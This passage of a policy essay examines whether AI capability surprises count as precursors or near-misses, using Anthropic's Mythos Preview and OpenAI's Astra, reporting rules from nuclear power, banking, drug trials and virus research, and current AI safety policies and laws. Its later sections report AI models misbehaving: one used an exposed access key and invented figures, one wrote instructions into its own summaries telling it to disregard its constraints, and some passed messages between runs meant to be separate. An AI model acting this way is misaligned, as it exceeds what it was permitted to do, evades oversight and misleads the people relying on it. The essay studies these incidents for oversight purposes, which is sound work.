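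A skill that nobody thought to predict, such as identifying who wrote anonymous posts, usually belongs in the same category as the 75% score. A general protection, such as a limit on who can use the model, might still help. But the path to harm is easy to describe. For example, a government could use the model to find a dissident.

Two real cases are harder to place, largely because neither company has published what it expected.

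### Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks with very little human direction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call its skill at building attacks a "step-change" over earlier models. They were most concerned by its ability to combine several steps into a complete attack, which they give as one of the main reasons for the model's restricted release.

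The early signs during training led Anthropic to expect a strong model, but it is unclear whether it expected this level of hacking skill. The cybersecurity chapter of the system card gives no earlier prediction of it, and no dated forecast appears to be public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anyone who based a forecast only on the amount of security training would not have predicted them.

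The closest thing to a forecast comes from outside the company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

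Seven months is a large gap, and even the bottom of the interval is above the trend. But Epoch AI published this in June, two months after the announcement, and used some benchmarks that had only recently come out. Anthropic could not have had that trend line when it trained the model.

The index also mostly measures one skill, building attacks on known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so much of the rise may have come from the extra searching. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field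 that was already improving rapidly.

For the public, the skill did not outrun the safeguards, because only selected partners got access to the model. But Anthropic states that its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this restriction. The company's leaders chose it after seeing the results, and a less cautious company could have followed the same policy and released the model publicly. People will disagree about whether to call that decision a working safeguard or good fortune, but a lab that wants to rely on such a restriction next time should write it into its policy.

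Internal use of the model was at least partly a near-miss, because Anthropic had not understood the risk of the early versions. It is uncertain how long that remained the case. Epoch AI distinguishes an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking skill, from the much stronger version that partners received in April, so staff may not have had access to the full skill for all six weeks. Anthropic also reports that, late in its evaluations, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

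The early internal use of Mythos Preview was a precursor, and the breakout during testing was arguably a near-miss. The underlying skill was a capability surprise only if it exceeded the developer's forecast, which outsiders have never seen.

### Astra

OpenAI's public predictions stopped one level below the one Astra reached. In January 2026, a month after the company began planning for each new model to reach High, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that OpenAI would "reach the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework soon" (CISO Marketplace, *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold*, 2026). The prediction was vague, but it proved correct in February, when OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI appears to have made no comparable public prediction about Critical, and its August and September posts about Astra contain nothing about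 what anyone inside the company had expected.

On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded "last night", based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical. Under the company's definition, a Critical model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at High.

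Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of the software flaws in that benchmark might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that no model had reached this level before.

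As with Mythos Preview, the public was never exposed to the gap. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, strengthened its protections and planned to give only a small group of testers early access to the most advanced hacking skills. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For development, however, there is good evidence for the third step of the argument. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, so that work had been running under protections the company considered too weak once it knew more about the model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long Astra had the skill before the tests detected it. The company restarted its largest paused training run on August 28.

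The pause doesn't prove that harm was close. OpenAI set the new requirements cautiously, and the older controls might well have held. But part of Astra's safety margin was accidental. OpenAI had already paused some training and started to tighten its research systems after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI models other than Astra. Without those changes, Astra might have spent July under even weaker controls.

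OpenAI later tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This makes harm through unauthorised actions look less likely. But by then OpenAI had spent weeks improving its safety training, so the result may not apply to the versions running before August 7.

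OpenAI's posts report no harm from Astra and no event during its development that came close to causing harm. On the public evidence, Astra was a precursor during development. A near-miss would require an event such as an attempt to misuse the model that failed only by luck.

### The claim that survives

Suppose a model turns out to be more capable than its developer forecast. The surprise is a precursor if the model has already run in a setting where the safeguards might not have contained the extra capability, and if someone can describe a path from there to serious harm. It becomes part of a near-miss only if events began to follow that path and chance or another barrier stopped them.

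This leaves out the chess skill and every other surprise with no plausible route to harm. It also leaves out a dangerous skill that the lab finds on an isolated machine before anyone has relied on the safeguards, and a result within a margin the lab planned and wrote down. These may still be serious forecasting errors, and a lab that wants to improve its forecasts should record them. Finally, it leaves out false surprises, such as a high score caused by a flaw in the test.

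The most troubling omission from a log of surprises is a lab that correctly forecast a score of 75%, and so had no surprise to log, but went ahead with safeguards meant for 40%. Its model creates the same 1 in 500 risk over the month, and if an attack fails by luck, the lab has had a near-miss.

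## Fields that already report departures from prediction

A lab can act on a surprise without first deciding whether it was a near-miss. Official rules in nuclear power, banking, drug trials and virus research set out what people must do when a result departs from a prediction, and these rules often apply before anyone knows whether the departure is dangerous.

### Nuclear reactors

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons from one splitting atom go on to split others. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each one causes. A reactor with k equal to 1 is "critical", which here only means that the chain reaction keeps going at a steady rate. Reactivity measures how far k is from 1:

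$$\rho = \frac{k - 1}{k}$$

Engineers write this as Δk/k and give it as a percentage, so a k of 1.01 is a reactivity of about 1%.

Before a nuclear plant starts up with new fuel, its engineers predict how reactive the core will be as the fuel burns. Operators keep the chain reaction at a constant rate when the reactor is running steadily, so they have to infer how reactive the core itself is from how much neutron-absorbing material this takes. A core that needs more absorber than predicted is more reactive than the engineers thought.

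The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of standard specifications for one common family of American reactors, requires measured reactivity to stay within 1% Δk/k of the prediction, in either direction. Operators check this after each refuelling, before the reactor returns to normal power. After the equivalent of 60 days at full power, they typically check again every 31 full-power days. If the gap exceeds the limit, the plant has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and safety analysis, decide whether the core is acceptable for continued operation, and set any necessary restrictions. If it misses that deadline, it must shut the reactor down within six hours.

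Operators get far less time to respond when a measurement is dangerous than when a prediction is wrong. If the hottest part of the core exceeds its limit, they have 15 minutes to cut power by at least 1% for every 1% of excess. They have a week to respond to a wrong prediction because the reactor may still be safe. But the safety analysis relies on the same understanding of the core as the prediction, so an error in one casts doubt on the other. A lab with a similar rule for wrong predictions would have to re-examine its safety reasoning if a model scored 75% on a hacking test against a forecast of 40%, even if the lab had prepared its safeguards for a score of 80%.

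The specifications also limit the position of the control rods, in addition to the 1% limit on prediction error. In the four hours before the reactor becomes critical during start-up, operators must verify that the rods' estimated position when it does is within the plant's limits. If the reactor is critical and the rods are too far in, operators generally have an hour to confirm that they could still shut it down with enough margin, or to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons. They have two hours to move the rods back. If they fail, they have another six hours to stop the chain reaction from sustaining itself.

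Plants also run broader tests on a refuelled core. An ISO standard (2022) calls for a programme of physics tests before a pressurised water reactor returns to normal operation. The results must agree with the design predictions within criteria set beforehand.

A lab should be careful about copying the part of the 1% rule that lets a plant adjust its predictions to match its measurements during those first 60 full-power days. In a document about the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, the NRC explains that the adjusted figure "simply becomes the new predicted value". This makes sense for checking whether the fuel is burning as expected, because a constant offset would otherwise skew every later comparison. But it can hide the original error unless the plant keeps the first prediction. A lab that refitted its trend line after each model would have the same problem.

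### Banks

Banks forecast how much they could lose on their trades. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is €10 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators let some banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) they need. An overly optimistic model therefore leaves a bank with too little capital, much as a capability forecast that is too low can leave a lab with weak safeguards.

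The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a test for these forecasts in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The version in force since January 2023 is in the Committee's *Internal models approach*. Each day on which the loss exceeds the forecast is an "exception", and the bank counts its exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

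| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Some rulebooks, including the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Backtesting*, use the older name "yellow" for the middle zone. The multiplier applies to a capital figure from the bank's own model, so going from four exceptions to ten raises the requirement by a third. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model. Trading desks are also tested individually, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from the model to a standard formula.

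An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year, so a single one proves little. The amber zone covers five to nine exceptions because either an accurate or an inaccurate model could produce that many. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from Saudi Arabia's central bank, encourages banks in this zone to present more information about their models. If days are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone, and a model whose forecasts fail twice as often as they should has about a 44% chance of staying in it.

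The bank must still document and explain every exception, including those in the green zone. A lab could do the same each time a model exceeds its forecast, but draw conclusions about its forecasters only after several cases.

The Basel rules also close some loopholes that a lab's log might leave open. A bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The higher count applies, so quick trading can't conceal a bad forecast. If the bank can't calculate the loss or the forecast for a day, that day counts as an exception. Under a similar rule, a lab would gain nothing by declaring an embarrassing result unscoreable. A bank could still avoid exceptions by overstating its risks, but this would normally raise its capital requirement. A lab faces no similar penalty for forecasting very wide ranges.

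The rule, like a count of exceedances, does not distinguish narrow misses from enormous ones. It also leaves out unexpectedly large profits, which can also be evidence that a model underestimates how much prices move.

### Drug trials

In a drug trial, the prediction is the list of known risks in the investigator brochure, a description of the drug that the sponsor, usually the company developing it, writes for the doctors running the trial. Under the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the US rule for trials of experimental drugs, a reaction is "unexpected" if the brochure doesn't list it, or doesn't list it in as specific or severe a form. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. A reaction known from similar drugs is also unexpected unless the brochure lists it for this one.

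So "unexpected" depends on what the sponsor wrote down, not on whether anyone was surprised. The same test would help with skills that nobody thought to forecast, such as identifying anonymous writers. If the lab had listed the serious skills it expected, that skill would count as unexpected because it wasn't on the list.

The drug rule sets no numerical threshold for reporting a new kind of reaction. The sponsor must report any serious unexpected reaction (such as death, hospitalisation or lasting disability) if there is evidence that the drug caused it. It must also report any "clinically important" increase in how often serious reactions already on the list occur. It has 15 calendar days to notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and all the doctors taking part in its trials, but must notify the FDA within seven days if an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening. In each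 15-day report, the sponsor must identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse what the new one adds.

The regulation starts the seven-day deadline when the sponsor first receives the information, but starts the 15-day deadline when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. A slow decision could delay a report, although the sponsor has a separate duty to review safety information promptly. The FDA's *IND Application Reporting Safety Reports*, a plain-language summary, instead counts the 15 days from first receipt. A lab would face the same choice of starting point, since it may take weeks to work out whether a surprising score is real.

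Most of these reports describe serious reactions that have already harmed someone, so they are not about near-misses. But the sponsor must also report animal or laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, such as signs that a drug causes cancer. These results are the closest equivalent to a capability evaluation, which can also reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Under the regulation, such a finding is expected to lead to a change in the trial, the brochure or what participants agree to.

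Sponsors have considerable control because they write the brochure and make the first judgement about what caused a reaction. A sponsor might be tempted to list every conceivable reaction in vague terms so that nothing counts as unexpected. The requirement that a listing match the reaction's detail and severity makes this harder. The regulation also makes reporting less risky by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm.

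### Virus research

The reactor, bank and drug rules contain no figures on how many errors they have caught. The virus rule applied to one grant, and its public record is detailed largely because the rule failed.

In 2014 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gave the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. A staff report by Democrats on the congressional Select Subcommittee that investigated the pandemic describes how the Wuhan researchers built chimeras, which combined the main structure of one coronavirus with the spike protein of another, the part that lets a virus enter cells. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that could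 reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), from the health department that oversees NIH, reports that NIAID asked EcoHealth in May 2016 whether the pause covered its work. EcoHealth answered that the new viruses were highly unlikely to have any pathogenic potential, and offered to stop and inform NIAID if they grew much better than set benchmarks. NIAID let the work continue and made a version of this offer a condition of the grant. If a chimera grew more than ten times (one log) better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with that virus and send NIAID the data.

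This arrangement resembles an AI lab's position more than the other three do. NIAID accepted lighter oversight because it expected the viruses to be harmless, and it wrote down in advance what result would cast doubt on that expectation.

But the condition kept changing. NIAID accidentally left it out of the 2017 grant notice. The June 2018 notice no longer required EcoHealth to stop, only to notify NIAID "immediately" if the new virus's growth was more than ten times greater. It also changed the comparison from the parent virus to "wild type strains".

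The dispute concerns an experiment on mice with the human version of the receptor that these viruses use to enter cells. Mice infected with a chimera became sicker than those infected with WIV1, the virus that provided its main structure. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the chimera's viral load was 1,000 to 10,000 times greater. In a letter to Congress, NIH (2021) called the outcome "an unexpected result of the research" and said that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. NIH learned of it from a progress report that was due in September 2019 but that EcoHealth submitted in August 2021.

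The letter also explained that the viruses studied under the grant were genetically too distant from SARS-CoV-2 to have caused the pandemic. The congressional Democrats found no evidence that work under the grant had led to the virus, though they noted that the Wuhan institute was still withholding its laboratory notebooks.

In comments printed with the HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), EcoHealth maintained that it had already reported the same experiment in April 2018, in the previous year's progress report, and had discussed that report with NIH in July. It also denied that the result showed enhanced growth. The researchers had counted copies of the virus's genome, which include copies from dead or incomplete viruses, and had not measured the amount of infectious virus. The chimera was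 ahead only early in the experiment, which used few mice.

NIH's experts concluded that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments. EcoHealth asked the Wuhan institute for the notebooks, which might have settled the question, but never received them. The experiment's date affects which version of the condition applied. If EcoHealth is right, the experiment took place in the year when the grant notice had no such condition. However, NIAID's 2016 letter did include one, and HHS maintains that it still applied.

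EcoHealth's argument about measurement deserves to be taken seriously, and the auditors did not judge the science. Its explanation for the late report is much weaker. The group claimed that NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH's logs showed no lockout. The Select Subcommittee Democrats also pointed out that EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, could have emailed the report, as he had an earlier one, and that he wrote to colleagues in September 2019 that he still had to finish it.

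NIH was also at fault. Its policy required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but it waited almost two years. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that a progress report does not count as immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly defined how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it. NIH agreed to write a definition.

In 2023, HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In May 2024 it suspended EcoHealth, citing its failure to notify NIH, its late report, poor monitoring and missing records. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) concerned the debarment of Daszak, whose job at EcoHealth had ended in the month it was issued. Yet if EcoHealth had notified NIH promptly in 2018, the only result would have been a review of whether the research needed new aims or stronger biosafety measures.

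### How AI development compares

| Field | Was the baseline written beforehand? | Is the quantity agreed? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Yes, though plants can adjust it early on | Yes | The plant, under NRC rules |
| Banks | Yes, for every trading day | Yes | The bank, with a supervisor who can raise its capital requirement |
| Drug trials | Yes, in the brochure | Partly, because severity and cause need judgement | The sponsor, which must notify the FDA |
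| Virus grant | Yes, but the wording changed | No | EcoHealth, with NIH relying on its reports |

AI developers can write a baseline beforehand, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Marin for its large models. But neither Mythos Preview nor Astra had a public, dated forecast of its hacking skill. If Anthropic and OpenAI had private forecasts, they could apply any of the four rules internally, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they had.

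A lab also has too few major models to copy the bank rule directly. A bank forecasts the same quantity 250 times a year, so it can wait for a pattern. A lab that waited for five surprises about hacking might wait for years while the models became more dangerous. The reactor rule fits a lab's most important forecasts better, because one large departure is enough to require a review. It also covers results that fall too far below the forecast, so a similar rule would have prompted Anthropic to look into Mythos Preview's score of zero on the DNA-screening test, which the company believed was mainly a grading error.

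Agreeing on what to measure is harder. Nuclear operators and the NRC mean the same thing by reactivity, and trading losses can be counted in euros. Hacking skill has no such unit, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could look far better than GPT-5 on one set of challenges and slightly worse on another. In the argument over genome copies and infectious virus, both sides likewise accepted that there was a tenfold limit but disagreed about what it applied to. A rule requiring labs to report "a large increase in cyber capability" would probably fail for the same reason. Naming the test, the number of attempts and the tools would prevent much of that argument, though people could still disagree about whether the test reflects real danger.

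In all four fields, the organisation that made or relied on the prediction also takes the first measurement, as AI developers usually do. A bank's supervisor, however, knows both the forecast and the result. METR, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested AI models independently, but they can't tell whether a score exceeded the developer's forecast unless the developer shows them the forecast. They would also need the records behind a disputed score, such as transcripts of the model's attempts. NIH had the authority to demand the equivalent records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never received them.

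## What AI companies and laws now require to be reported

Suppose the example lab's model scores 75% on the hacking test instead of the 40% the lab forecast, but nobody has misused it and it has done nothing its users didn't want. A nuclear plant whose core departed too far from its prediction would have a week to re-examine its safety analysis, even if the reactor was running normally. AI developers have no single rule like that. They have their own safety policies, some new laws and an industry agreement, and most of these apply only when a model causes harm, misbehaves or reaches a dangerous level of ability.

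### Anthropic's test for unexpectedly fast progress

The company rule that comes closest to mentioning a forecast is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic will consider its models to have reached the policy's capability threshold for automated research if they could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold reached if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

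The acceleration test has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. In symbols, the condition is

$$r \geq 2 \times \max(r_{\text{expected}},\ r_{\text{fastest}})$$

where r is the new rate of progress. Second, it must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued. Faster progress that comes only from hiring more people or buying more computers doesn't count.

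Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would have produced in two. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which multiplies its "effective" compute by 9. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so the developer would need an 81-fold increase in a single year to meet the condition.

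A surprise would have to be large to meet that test. On the AECI scale, a year at double speed would leave a developer's best model 13.6 points above the old trend line, and Mythos Preview was only 5.8 points above it. The test also counts acceleration that a developer expects, so the developer doesn't have to wait a year, but the result then depends on how it measures the trend. Some of Anthropic's ratios for the bend at Mythos Preview were below the required factor of two, and others were above it. Even with a ratio above two, the model would have failed the second condition, because Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend.

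The expected rate is a kind of forecast, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to write it down in advance with a date and a range. The wording is also ambiguous. If Anthropic's staff come to expect AI to speed up their work, the expected rate rises, and on a literal reading the actual rate must be double that higher figure. The phrase about the absence of significant AI contributions probably applies to both baselines, which would avoid this problem.

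In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not cover cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady or falling. A lab that forecast a slowdown and got steady progress could therefore miss its forecast badly and still be far from the threshold. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to turn into a workable test.

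The hacking score would not count either, because the test covers overall capabilities and none of the policy's other thresholds is about hacking as such. They concern chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that might sabotage important work. If the example lab had adopted Anthropic's policy, the lab could leave its 75% score unreported unless it decided that the hacking skill made one of those dangers worse.

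### Thirty days for a riskier internal model

Anthropic must publish a risk analysis, even if no harm or misbehaviour has occurred, when it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish. The duty covers risks from automated research and from "high-stakes misalignment", in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems could use that access for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Hacking skill matters for the second risk because a model that is better at hacking may also be better at getting around the company's own controls.

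This rule requires a comparison with earlier models, not with the forecast. If Anthropic correctly predicts that its next model will be far more dangerous, it must still publish the analysis. Anthropic need not publish one for a model that does much better than predicted but is no riskier than its predecessor. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so a slow assessment delays publication, as it can under the 15-day rule for drug trials.

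A similar rule applies to public releases. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any model it has already analysed. Greater capability is enough to trigger this rule, but the comparison is again with older models, not with Anthropic's forecast for the new one.

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, are more likely to reveal a bad forecast. Each report must revisit decisions made since the last one to use riskier models internally, and discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable given what the company has learned. If Anthropic let its staff use a model because early tests suggested it was weak, and the model then proved strong, the company would have to reconsider that decision in writing, provided the model was risky enough to fall within the report's scope. At least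 200 employees receive the full report, while the public version may have redactions.

Staff can also report possible violations of the policy, anonymously or under their own names. Recipients include the official responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not report to that official. Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct any violation it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update that also covers unconfirmed reports. If a confirmed violation involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must promptly tell the board and may tell the public.

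This system protects people who think the company has broken its rules, but missing a forecast doesn't break any. An employee could report that Anthropic had failed to publish a required 30-day analysis, but would have no violation to report if they thought the hacking forecast had been far too low. According to Anthropic's online log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), staff have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations since early 2026. That might help someone who isn't sure whether their concern involves a violation.

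### The safety margin Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, relied more on prediction. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests also had to be strict enough that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

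After passing a test, a developer could increase effective compute fourfold before testing again and still have a factor of 1.5 left in its safety margin. If a model reached the dangerous level after only a threefold increase, the margin would have proved too small before the next test was due, and everyone could have agreed that the prediction was wrong and by how much.

Anthropic had trouble meeting these requirements. Its review of the policy's first year found that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not make predictions of that kind confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observations and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

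The October 2024 version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than well. That is a good reason for the longer interval, since a rushed test can miss what a model can do. Anthropic was probably also right that nobody could justify the buffer's figure of six. But without a number, it is much harder to find out that a prediction was wrong. Anthropic could report a delay of three days because the policy had a deadline, but it has no comparable way to report that an informal estimate was too low.

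Version 3.4 ties neither its testing nor its reports to increases in compute and has no numerical buffer.

### OpenAI separates capability from behaviour

OpenAI's rules cover capability as well as behaviour, but in different documents, and only the rules on behaviour set public deadlines for disclosure.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff write up a model's capability test results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that assesses whether the model has reached a threshold. The framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and to smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, so a surprise can be a reason for a full assessment. But the framework doesn't tie "unexpectedly" to a written forecast, and the assessment goes to the company's own committee. Under these rules, OpenAI would record the 75% as a test result but might not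 record the 40% forecast beside it.

In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may get from it in practice. OpenAI also adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

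These precautions make it less likely that an underestimate will leave a model with weak safeguards. But like OpenAI's earlier planning assumption about High, they don't create a record of underestimates.

The Governance Framework also refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge whether it qualifies and how severe it is, investigate the cause, and determine whether the law requires a report or whether a voluntary one is advisable. An employee could raise the surprising hacking score through this process. It is unclear whether the score would count as an incident, because the framework leaves the definition to the plan and describes that definition only as broad and suited to operational decisions.

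Another part of the Governance Framework may be more useful. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it documents its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. It could write that its reasons depend on the model scoring below 60% on the hacking test. If the model then scored 75%, OpenAI would have to reconsider the decision, without anyone having to argue about whether an incident had occurred.

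OpenAI's rules on behaviour are newer and more specific. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models depart from what people intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then put it on one of these tracks:

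- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation, usually a complex one involving other organisations, takes longer.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, though legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure how significant a case is.

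Each of OpenAI's first six reports describes a model doing something it should not have done, although the company's term for what they cover, "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, would also cover a surprising skill. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes one model that looked for earnings figures, found and used an access key that someone had exposed online, and invented the figures when it still could not find them. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote unauthorised instructions into the summaries it used to continue long tasks, and some of these instructions told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

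A surprising skill could become public through this framework if a model revealed it by misbehaving. In one case OpenAI reported, models used an internal software repository to pass requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. If nobody at OpenAI had expected models to find this channel, the report also disclosed a capability surprise. But if a model had found the same channel during a test, told the researchers and left it alone, it would have shown much the same skill, and OpenAI would have had no misalignment to report.

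Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents happened because OpenAI's controls had been inadequate and "model capabilities have grown faster than we expected". The second reason is an admission of a forecasting error, although the interview was about behaviour. Like OpenAI's posts about Astra, it includes no forecast, date or size of error. OpenAI argues for disclosing misalignment because outsiders need evidence they can examine for themselves, and that argument applies equally well to missed forecasts.

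OpenAI's later guidelines could connect a model's capability with its behaviour. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes it as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complexities that are hard to anticipate. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

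The example lab might argue in its safety case that its model is too weak at hacking to escape its test environment. The 75% score would undermine that argument, so the lab should have to write a new one before training continues. But the guidelines mainly cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Unless a company also records the capability that each argument assumes, a reviewer may not notice that the assumption has failed.

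### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger protection. It also sets lower alert thresholds on its tests, to warn it when a model may reach one of these levels before the next round of testing. Choosing an alert threshold means predicting how quickly the model will improve in the meantime.

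Google DeepMind also intends to evaluate models that could show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. Like Anthropic's rule for new releases, this compares models with each other. If a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response. If the company concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unaddressed material risk to public safety, it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities.

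The hacking score could lead to a warning to a government, but only if it was high enough. If the alert threshold were 80%, the 75% score would set off no alert, despite being an enormous forecasting error. It would be more worrying if a model passed both the alert threshold and the critical level between two tests. The developer would respond to the danger, but could easily overlook its error in estimating how fast the model was improving.

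### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
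- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

This list does not include the theft of a model if nobody is hurt, or a dangerous skill that nobody has used. Deception is the only entry that does not require harm, but it still requires the model to have misbehaved. The 75% score would therefore not be reportable, even if the lab had forecast 5%.

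SB 53 could still bring the score to the state's attention in another way. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If the surprising score changed the lab's assessment, the next summary should reflect that. The state would then learn about the risk, but probably not that the lab had expected a much weaker model.

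New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and its definition of a critical safety incident is very similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report one to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered events such as a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of severe harm. That version would have included many near-misses but not the 75% score, because a good test result is neither a failure of controls nor an unrequested action.

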